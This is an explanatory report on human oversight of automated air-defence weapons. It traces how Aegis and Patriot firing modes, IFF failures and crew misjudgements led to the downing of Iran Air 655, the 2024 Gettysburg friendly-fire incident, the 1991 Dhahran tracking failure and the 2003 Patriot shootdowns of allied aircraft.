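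That mistake began with IFF. Civilian and military aircraft both reply in what the Navy calls Mode III, but only military aircraft reply in Mode II. The airliner replied correctly in Mode III throughout its flight, but the supervisor also saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. His IFF display sent queries to any aircraft in an area he had selected, and that area did not move with the airliner's track. He had left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Radar and radio signals were carrying unusually far that day, so a military aircraft parked at the airport could have sent the Mode II reply. Command and Decision, which matches replies to tracks, never recorded one from the airliner.

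The second error was about altitude. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, he heard that the aircraft was descending. The tapes show that it climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor making the reports was convinced an F-14 was attacking and had unconsciously altered the data to match that belief. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler explanation, that the sailor read out the shrinking distance and others took it for altitude. The captain's air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on a small readout in front of him but relied on what he heard. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude.

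Captain Will Rogers had known of the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. He had told his superior that he would shoot at 20 miles, but held fire when the aircraft reached that distance. His crew had broadcast repeated warnings, but the airliner's pilots were probably not listening to the emergency frequency. One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The admiral who agreed to the engagement had no live data link to check the cruiser's report, so his approval was based on the same mistake. Rogers had turned the firing key, and at 10 miles an operator pressed the button to authorise firing. The airliner's speed and the distance at which the missiles hit it suggest that there were about 20 seconds in which to abort.

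People therefore took several positive actions before the missiles left. Even the ship's one working Phalanx, though in automatic mode, was on "hold fire". The tactical computer did not select the airliner for them, and it held better information than the captain received. Poor display design contributed, through the IFF patch and the missing altitude, but the main cause was that people misjudged the aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense report also records that on the frigate USS *Sides*, some 18 miles away, two sailors recalled judging the track to be an airliner carrying pilgrims. Their captain judged it harmless, partly because it would not pass close to his ship. Unlike the captain who fired, he was not in a gun battle.

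### Would automatic rules have spared the airliner?

Scharre argues that rules written in advance might have spared Flight 655. The airliner was on a commercial route and answering IFF, so "well-crafted Aegis doctrine should not have fired", and a computer would not have lost track of those facts during a gun battle. Fogarty's findings give this some support. He wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if Command and Decision had been his only source. At launch the airliner was flying at 385 knots, at almost 13,000 feet, and giving a civilian IFF reply, so it would not have met three of the conditions in the invented cruise-missile statement.

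But Rogers feared a fighter, and a rule covering fighters would have been hard to write without also covering this airliner. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots, and Airbuses normally climbed at 350 to 370. Iranian military aircraft had used civilian IFF modes and sometimes followed airline routes. An attacker could exploit a rule that exempted every aircraft with a civilian reply, but without that exemption airliners would have to rely on altitude. After the disaster, Fogarty recommended telling Iran that US ships would presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf to be no threat only if it flew above 25,000 feet. That rule would not have cleared Flight 655, whose assigned altitude was 14,000 feet.

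A statement could also have acted on the crew's errors. The track began as "unknown-assumed enemy", and operators entered it into the system as an F-14. Any rule that used the identity label would have treated it as hostile. Aegis could not have corrected the label by itself. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. The public version of the report leaves the section on the ship's own combat doctrine blank, so readers cannot tell which statements the *Vincennes* had loaded.

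Scharre's reconstruction also differs from the Navy's timeline. He writes that an F-14 took off close to the airliner and that the crew confused the two tracks. In the Navy's account, the next aircraft took off about seven minutes after the airliner, almost as the missiles were launched, and its type is redacted in the public version.

The biggest difficulty is that Auto-Special lets a computer fire but doesn't let it stop the captain from firing. The captain can still shoot manually at a track that matches no statement, so Rogers could have fired on Flight 655 anyway. To save the airliner, the computer would have needed either a veto or a way to alert the captain. The official recommendations took the second approach. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF patch follow the selected track, and Crowe suggested a label showing whether an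 aircraft was climbing or descending. These remedies are more convincing than automatic fire because they address the two errors the tapes revealed. Even so, Crowe doubted that the correct altitude alone would have changed the decision, while General George Crist, who reviewed the findings before Crowe did, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal.

### USS *Gettysburg* fires on its own carrier's jets

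Scharre wrote in 2018 that nearly thirty years had passed without another accident like that of the *Vincennes*. He credited the Navy's habits of training, checking and learning from near misses, which accident researchers associate with "high-reliability organisations". On 22 December 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea.

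The jets were returning to the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* after a night of US strikes on the Houthis in Yemen and a Houthi attack with drones and cruise missiles. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was directing the carrier group's air defence. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The two airmen aboard watched the cruiser's missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later, a second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another Super Hornet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

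The Navy released its 152-page investigation, with many passages blacked out, in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people who could have challenged a mistake did not do so firmly enough. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's strikes. Its captain told investigators he was surprised when commanders reassigned strike aircraft to air defence. Some of his crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the ship's system listed the two jets as "unknown".

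Equipment that should have corrected the picture was also failing. TWZ lists repeated losses of Link 16, the data network through which American aircraft report their positions, and several breakdowns of the IFF system. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was faulty that night. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead had problems too. The cruiser had also reduced its own radar coverage to let its helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.

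Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three Aegis cruisers, had given a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* in February 2025. He wrote that before any missile launch, the ship automatically sends a coded challenge in Mode V, the secure military form of IFF, and cannot fire at an aircraft that answers correctly. The Super Hornets carried the equipment to answer this challenge. By his account, the Command and Decision software had faults that the Navy had not disclosed to the ship, and three kinds of message kept getting stuck in it: Mode V replies, position reports from Link 16 and reports from the ship's electronic-warfare operators. One sailor had received a correct reply from the jet before the radar coverage went down. Another recognised the jet's radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck.

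Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the investigation came out, so his details call for some caution. The official findings support part of his account, including IFF failures and a problem with Link 16 position reports. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

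Published accounts of the investigation don't name the Aegis setting in use, but they attribute the decision to fire to the captain. Task & Purpose reported that investigators called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said people at several levels could have prevented it. Fogarty, by contrast, had found that the captain of the *Vincennes* acted prudently on the information he had. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), the investigators also found that the *Gettysburg*'s crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology.

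The *Gettysburg*'s failure was close to the opposite of the *Vincennes*'s in 1988. The *Vincennes* had good data in its computer and bad reports on its voice circuits, so its captain might have done better to trust the machine. On the *Gettysburg*, the machine was losing evidence that the jets were friendly, and a sailor who distrusted it and shouted might have saved them. A general instruction to trust the computer more, or less, would have helped one ship and harmed the other. Aegis's faults also made the *Gettysburg* captain's mistake easier to make and harder to notice, though no published account shows that the system recommended the shot. The case therefore falls between a person's own misjudgement and the approval of a machine's bad recommendation.

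Automatic rules would not obviously have done better here either. A statement with an IFF condition would have depended on the same missing replies. A minimum speed might have protected the jets, because an aircraft preparing to land on a carrier flies much more slowly than a cruise missile. But the Houthis were also sending slow drones, and a rule that covered them would have had to drop that minimum speed.

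*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. Doctrine statements are a partial exception, since a captain can rewrite them for every deployment. But if Eyer is right, the captain of the *Gettysburg* could not have written doctrine statements to work around the software faults, because nobody had told him about them.

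The people supervising the engagement did not stop it in time. Air Force Times reports that somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes. The second missile left about a minute after the first. Supervised operation depends on such intervention, and the supervisors here were overseeing a person, who decides more slowly than a computer.

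### Automatic settings in the Red Sea

In the Red Sea fighting of 2023 to 2025, Aegis ships faced the kind of targets for which the Navy wrote its saturation doctrine. Houthi attacks sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide (Fortune, 2024). In TWZ's *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, a retired cruiser captain described the strain of working in a combat information center, where everybody wears a headset, typically with a different circuit in each ear, while other voices come in from the carrier and its aircraft. The *Vincennes* crew had the same problem in 1988, when so many people used one internal circuit that it was hard to get information across.

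Officers have said much less about what they let the computer do automatically. Fabey's *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations* reports that the captain of the destroyer USS *Carney*, which shot down Houthi missiles and drones in October 2023, praised the technicians ashore who helped the crew use and adapt Aegis. His published remarks do not mention automatic settings. The naval strategist James Holmes told Navy Times that he had "no idea what specific doctrine our ships are using" to decide how many missiles to fire at each target. He also called the Navy "pretty cagey with operational details".

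No public source appears to confirm that any ship has fired in combat under Auto-Special, in the Red Sea or anywhere else. Americans for Responsible Innovation was describing what Aegis can do when it listed the system in April 2026 among weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence that ships never used the setting, because the Navy has good reason to hide from the Houthis how its defences respond. Successful interceptions don't show which mode a ship used either, since a practised crew can engage a single subsonic missile in manual or Semi-Auto. The Navy has not published the second-by-second records that would show how its crews handled faster missiles or several arriving together.

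## Patriot: semi-automatic and automatic modes

A Patriot crew has less control over its rules of fire than an Aegis captain does. The crew can adjust some settings and choose between a semi-automatic and an automatic engagement mode. The US Army built Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe and began fielding it in 1984. Upgrades from 1988 onwards also let it engage short-range ballistic missiles, which leave far less time to decide.

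### The battery and the people above it

The battery is Patriot's basic firing unit. Its radar has a fixed, flat antenna, and a computer steers the beam electronically, so one radar can search, track, send IFF queries and guide missiles. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a manual for crews, places up to eight launchers between 120 m and 1 km from the radar. Each launcher holds four of the original missiles or, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, 16 of the later PAC-3 missiles, which destroy a target by hitting it directly.

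During a battle, a crew of three sits in the engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter that also houses the weapons control computer, and nobody works at the radar or the launchers. One operator starts and monitors engagements, another makes sure the battery does not engage friendly aircraft, and a third runs the communications.

A battalion normally has six batteries. At its headquarters, an officer called the tactical director works with an assistant in a similar shelter, called the information and coordination central. They can assign targets to batteries and settle an aircraft's identity when two batteries identify it differently. Once one battery has engaged a target, the computer there sends the others a command to hold fire.

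The battalion is an Army unit, but the commander of the whole air campaign controls its fire, usually through the Air Force. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* describes two methods of control. Rules of engagement and airspace orders set out in advance what the batteries may do, and an Air Force control and reporting centre can also direct their fire during the battle by voice or data link. A battery can therefore be technically able to fire on its own but not have permission to.

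### What the object is, and whose

Patriot classifies an object largely by its speed, height and path. A Scud, the Soviet-designed ballistic missile that Iraq fired in 1991, flies at about five times the speed of sound, or 1,700 m/s, which no fighter can match. Other missiles are harder to tell from aircraft. An anti-radiation missile, which homes on the radar's emissions, can follow a path similar to that of a fast jet descending towards the battery.

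The 1987 U.S. Army manual describes aircraft identification as a running score. Every few seconds the computer adds points for friendly behaviour, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor, and subtracts them for suspicious behaviour, such as jamming or entering a prohibited area. The total determines whether the aircraft counts as a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile. Operators choose among three sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, but cannot change the values, which are classified.

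A correct reply to Mode 4, the encrypted military form of IFF at the time, overrides the score and marks the aircraft as a "true friend". Without that reply, the computer classifies the aircraft by its other points. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aircraft loses 15 points for entering a restricted area and another 15 for appearing suddenly at low altitude, and that the computer labels anything below −25 as hostile. A friendly jet that comes home low over a ridge, through a restricted area, scores −30, so the computer labels it hostile if its IFF equipment is broken but marks it as a true friend if the equipment works.

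The label then combines with an order called the weapons control status. In automatic mode, the computer may fire in the following cases.

| Weapons control status | Friend | Unknown | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | No | No | No |
| Tight | No | No | Yes |
| Free | No | Yes | Yes |

Crews can assign different statuses to different parts of the sky, such as "hold" around an area where friendly aircraft refuel. An operator can still fire manually at a hostile track there. A missing IFF reply matters most under "free", because the computer may then fire at an unknown track.

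### The moment of firing

In both modes, the computer keeps a list of the most threatening targets and reorders it once a second. For each target, it estimates how long the battery can wait before firing by subtracting the interceptor's flight time from the time the target needs to reach whatever the battery is defending. An aircraft 60 km away and flying at 250 m/s needs 240 seconds. If the interceptor needs 40 seconds to meet it, the crew has 200 seconds to decide. A Scud at the same distance needs about 35 seconds, and if the interceptor's flight takes 15, the crew has 20.

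In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator selects a target from the list and presses a switch to engage it, so a person approves each shot. In automatic mode, the computer works through the list and launches when each target comes within a suitable range, unless a person stops it.

According to the 1987 manual, the crew can set an "operator override time" of 0 to 30 seconds, which is how long a target must stay on the list before the computer may engage it. In 30 seconds, the aircraft in the example flies 7.5 km and the Scud about 50 km. A long override time is therefore practical against aircraft, which are also the targets most likely to be friendly, but hardly practical against ballistic missiles.

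Just before launch, the computer sends a last IFF query. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the shot, and a valid reply in one of the unencrypted modes puts it on hold. If the battery's IFF equipment is unavailable, the computer skips this check and launches. The check can therefore catch a mistaken label, but not one caused by a failure of the battery's own IFF equipment.

An operator can also order the battery to hold or cease fire. Switching off the radar is a drastic remedy that works even after launch. It destroys any of the battery's missiles in flight, because Patriot's missiles of that period depended on the radar for guidance, but it also loses every track and leaves the battery blind.

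The launchers have a separate setting, standby or ready. In standby they cannot fire, whatever the mode. When they are ready, a battery in semi-automatic mode waits for the operator, while one in automatic mode fires at the next track that qualifies. In automatic mode, if a qualifying track is already on the list, an order to bring the launchers to ready is in effect an order to fire. Someone who takes "ready" to be a preparatory step could give that order without meaning to shoot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders used standby as an extra safeguard after the first of the two shootdowns. Semi-automatic mode would also have required a human decision, but the operator would have made it by pressing a switch that plainly means "engage".

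### How automatic mode became normal

The fullest account of how the Army came to rely on automatic mode is by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars* that he asked an engineer at the main contractor where the logic for automatic mode came from. The engineer replied that the company had adapted it from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear-armed ballistic missiles, briefly in service in the 1970s. Once people authorized Safeguard to start, its computer controlled the battle largely without human input.

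That willingness to fire made sense for Safeguard, which would have intercepted warheads at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where there were no airliners and any warhead that got through would have done enormous damage. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, civilian traffic and misleading radar echoes, where the same willingness is much more dangerous. Hawley thinks the Army never fully understood the difference.

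He also charges that automatic mode was "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", meaning that once a crew had selected it, operators had few chances to influence the computer's reasoning during an engagement. The 1987 manual partly contradicts him. Crews could change the weapons control status, mark off areas, overrule an identity, lengthen the override time and hold fire on a single track. But most of these controls either set conditions in advance or block a shot at the end. They don't help an operator notice that the computer has mistaken an aircraft for a missile, which the operator must do to block the shot in time. The charge is also stronger for ballistic missiles than for aircraft, the threat the manual was written for, because missiles leave so little time to use any of the controls.

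Hawley took part in studies of Patriot before it entered service, when some people in the Army already wanted automatic to be its normal mode. The studies supported not making it the normal mode against aircraft, because the logic was "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. He writes that the guidance to units when Patriot entered service was not to use automatic mode. The Army kept the mode because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

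By February 1987, however, the U.S. Army manual described automatic as "the preferred engagement mode" because of the expected intensity of future conflicts. Either the guidance changed within about three years or different parts of the Army were giving different advice. Because the manual left the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedures, it does not show what crews did. But official support for automatic fire clearly predates the Gulf War, which Hawley treats as the turning point.

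In 1991 Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. Hawley accepts that they needed a high level of automation, since ballistic missiles are too fast and the calculations too complex for a person to take part in each step. But he argues that the Army's pride in Patriot's performance led to complacency, and then to trust in automatic mode that the evidence did not justify. Although no friendly aircraft had been shot down, there had been anecdotal reports of near misses caused by errors in classification and identification.

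Even Patriot's success against Scuds was in doubt. The project manager had assessed that it succeeded against 70% of them. In *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, found that the two main documents behind the figure did not support it. A success rate against Scuds was in any case a poor reason to trust Patriot around friendly aircraft, because a system could stop every real missile and still fire at aircraft that it mistakes for missiles.

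The Army's own trials provided better evidence on that risk. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the automatic engagement logic could misclassify tracks. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the people who use it.) Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and neither operator training nor units' battle procedures reflected the test findings. Developers assumed that operators would catch the computer's errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

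Many operators were poorly placed to catch Patriot's errors because they did not know there were any. They could go on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a ballistic or anti-radiation missile. Hawley describes the culture of the time as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". He also criticises his own profession, writing that specialists in human performance had failed to warn about the test results. In 1992 he had drafted a paper on the dangers of automation in air defence and urged caution in using automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

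Trust of this kind weakens semi-automatic mode too, because operators who see no reason to doubt the computer will press the switch quickly.

### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not engage the missile because of a software fault. The battery was running, unlike the *Stark*'s Phalanx, which was in standby when missiles hit the ship in 1987. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the computer handled time.

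When the radar first detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be a moment later. It then examines only the radar returns from the range gate, a small region around that point. If the object is there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and tracks it. If the range gate is in the wrong place, the computer discards the returns from the missile.

The prediction depends on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the computer cut it short. Based on GAO's figures, the error was about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second counted. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths, so the error adds up to about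 0.34 seconds.

If two clock readings had the same error, most of it would cancel when the computer subtracted one from the other. The range gate shifted too far for that, so the computer was presumably comparing times that it had converted in different ways. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in a third of a second, so even a small mismatch between the times mattered.

| Hours since the computer started | Error in the time | Shift of the range gate |
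|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 72 | 0.2472 s | 494 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

These distances imply a target moving at 2,000 m/s. At the 3,750 mph (about 1,700 m/s) that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 m. Either speed leads to the same diagnosis, that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had moved by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

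Changing the engagement mode would not have helped. Without a confirmed track, the computer had nothing to fire at in automatic mode and nothing to recommend to an operator in semi-automatic. An operator who must approve each shot can stop a bad one but cannot recover a target that the computer has filtered out. If the operators had known about the fault beforehand, they could have remedied it by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

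The fault had gone unnoticed partly because the Army was using Patriot in a new way. Its designers expected it to move often, run for only a few hours in one place, and face aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in place for long periods to guard bases and cities against targets more than twice as fast. American commanders had also declined to attach portable data recorders, fearing that these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February the Patriot project office received their data, which showed that the range gate shifted by 20% of its width after eight hours.

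The shift grows steadily with time, so those data were enough to calculate that tracking would fail at about 20 hours. Army officials did not make that calculation. They assumed that the Israelis were unusual in running their batteries for so long, but they did correct the software and released a new version on 16 February. On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. GAO reports that officials thought more detailed guidance unnecessary because they assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail. Delays in arranging wartime transport meant that the corrected software did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

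## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft

The US Army brought Patriot back to the Gulf for the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, with upgraded software and a new interceptor. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot was there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. A battery could also fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft after the computer had classified one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, and neither crew meant to fire at an aircraft.

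Soldiers had seen similar errors before the war began. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a Dallas television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, describes one such incident. Soldiers were watching what looked like an incoming Iraqi missile on their screens when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in and yelled at them not to shoot. They told Riggs they had come close to shooting down a Navy F-18. More often, the screens showed missiles where nothing was flying. Commanders and soldiers told him they had never seen such tracks before Kuwait, and Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them for practice. A battery in Jordan had the same trouble before the invasion. According to an internal Army report, which the Army posted online by mistake, nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about the problem.

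### Tornado ZG710

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 23:48 GMT (02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait), a Patriot missile hit the second aircraft, ZG710, at 17,938 feet, just after it had begun its descent. The strike killed both crew members.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, is the most detailed official account. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their system began to track the Tornado. As the aircraft began to descend, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen displayed it as one heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, launched.

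A person therefore approved the shot that hit the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence does not name the engagement mode, but it describes a crew that had time to decide and chose to fire, relying on the computer's mistaken classification. Hawley, the Army psychologist, attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. That reliance may explain the habits behind them, since the crew had learned to trust the system, but the system did not fire on the Tornado by itself.

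The computer's criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But waiting would have looked dangerous to a crew who believed a missile was about to hit them, and they had been trained to engage early. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected the specific threat from Iraq and how to recognise false alarms.

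The missing IFF reply is harder to explain. Ground crew tested the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 before engine start, and it passed. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft neither reported nor logged a fault with this one, which could mean that the IFF was working or that nobody checked it. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during its mission. It thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that some power failures would not trigger a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for aircraft returning without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew theirs had failed.

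All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code that could have given the battery a second check, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though it may have mattered less than that implies. The codes would have saved the Tornado only if the fault was confined to Mode 4, because a power failure that disabled the whole IFF system would have stopped a Mode 1 reply too.

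The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had no data link to show them what other radars were tracking. The board thought a wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. Air planners had also written the approach procedures for Ali Al Salem without allowing for the positions and range of the Patriot batteries.

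Early reports had put more of the blame on the Tornado's crew. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* repeated a report that the aircraft had failed to re-enter Kuwait through the zone for friendly aircraft. The battalion that Riggs had accompanied first heard that the dead airmen were at fault, and other press accounts said they had not switched on their IFF. The board rejected both explanations. It found that the aircraft had followed the published heights and speeds, and that the navigator had not disabled the IFF, by accident or on purpose.

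In findings published in May 2004, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British and American investigators agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement but differed over how much else had gone wrong. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. An IFF failure explains why the computer lacked proof that the Tornado was friendly, but not why it classified a descending aircraft as a missile or why the rules let the crew fire on that basis.

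### A systems analysis of the Tornado case

In a master's thesis at MIT, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) asked how so many people had come to depend on one radio reply, using a method that the engineer Nancy Leveson devised for investigating accidents. Leveson's method treats safety as a control problem, whereas traditional investigations look for a chain of failures, each causing the next. Every person or computer that controls something needs a goal, a means of acting, feedback and a model of what is being controlled. Accidents happen when that model is wrong, or when nobody enforces a necessary limit. The investigator begins with the equipment and crews involved, then asks why people at each higher level of command allowed the weaknesses below them.

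In the Tornado case, McCarthy found the same mistaken assumption at several levels. The Patriot crew assumed that Mode 4 would identify any friendly aircraft, and battalion headquarters may have let the battery work without a data link because it assumed the same. The RAF wing and the combined headquarters relied on a check made on the ground before take-off, and the Tornado's crew relied on a cockpit warning that did not cover every failure. Each group had some reason for confidence, but all of them depended on the Tornado's Mode 4 device.

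The analysis also covers decisions made long before the shootdown. Commanders knew that the battery's communications equipment was missing but let it operate anyway because nearby troops needed protection from missiles. McCarthy argues that the battalion could have read out narrower missile criteria over the radio relay beforehand, for the crew to enter by hand. He doubts that the relay would have been fast enough to identify the Tornado once the battery believed it was under attack. Both the air and land headquarters had liaison officers, yet the land side didn't warn its missile batteries that friendly aircraft would be close by.

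McCarthy worked from the published British and American reports, so the thesis offers a new way of organising the evidence but no new testimony. Some of its details go further than those reports. It describes the Tornado diving steeply in a "combat landing", whereas the Ministry of Defence records only that the aircraft had begun its descent. The method also does little to rank causes. A valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, according to the RAF board, while better liaison between headquarters might only have made it less likely. McCarthy's explanation is still more useful than CENTCOM's for preventing a repeat, because IFF equipment will keep failing and commanders can decide in advance what a battery may do when it has no other evidence.

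The case of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which fired on American jets in 2024, suggests that more equipment would not have been enough to prevent the Patriot shootdowns. Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, points out in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that everyone involved in the 2024 incident had Mode 5 IFF and the Link 16 data network. But the *Gettysburg*'s log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the preceding week, and its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing for that day's strikes, which did not include the plan for the defending fighters. Like the Patriot crew, the sailors knew little about which friendly aircraft to expect.

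### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

On 24 March, a US Air Force F-16 attacked a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. According to CENTCOM's account, which Fox News reported the next day, the battery's radar had locked onto the jet, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board says the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system.

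Pilots had become nervous about Patriot by then. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the air-power historian Benjamin Lambeth, who reported that quite a few aircrews had found a Patriot radar locked onto them. They had released chaff, manoeuvred hard and called radar-control aircraft to get the battery to break its lock.

The Patriot battery fired no missiles in this incident. The F-16 pilot fired the only shot, which was a human decision, though the battery's behaviour provoked it. Government Executive reported in July 2003 that the Patriot crew had left their system running automatically while they took cover, and that it had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, nobody was in a position to stop the system. That early report does not explain why the battery did not fire. Its launchers may have been in standby, or it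 may have been tracking the aircraft without permission to engage, as the Phalanx gun did when it followed an airliner.

### Lieutenant White's F/A-18

Soon after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* from a mission near Karbala, where the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division was advancing on Baghdad. Lieutenant Nathan White was in one of them. In his last e-mail home, avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003). The soldiers below were worried about missiles with chemical warheads, and Riggs had sat in on intelligence briefings that predicted heavy attacks with them in this area.

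The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the sequence of events from CENTCOM's summary. One Patriot battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which entered it as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and calculated that it was heading towards the battery. The crews at all three sites grew "increasingly confident" that they were watching the same genuine threat. According to Riggs's unnamed sources, the track looked more credible than any earlier false one because the display showed several batteries following it, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo Battery's own position.

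The agreement between the two radars was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because radars of the same design, running the same software in the same crowded airspace, can make the same mistake for the same reason. A check by an Air Force radar aircraft or a pilot would have been stronger evidence.

Commanders had been using the launchers' standby setting as a safeguard since the loss of the Tornado. Hawley writes that the tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode against ballistic missiles and already had a qualifying track, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know that the battery was in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do.

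This shot resulted from the automatic firing mode. A person removed the last obstacle to it, but nobody approved it in the way that the crew that shot down the Tornado approved theirs.

Some published accounts are unclear on this point. The Post reported that the command centre "ordered that two missiles be launched". NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of an NBC story, quotes the investigators more exactly: the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and two missiles then launched. That wording fits Hawley's account. AI Incident Database's *Incident 445*, an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, describes the misidentification as "prompting an operator to fire two missiles". It also wrongly assigns the Army's battery to the Navy. Anyone counting cases from such summaries could easily classify the F/A-18 shootdown as approved by a human.

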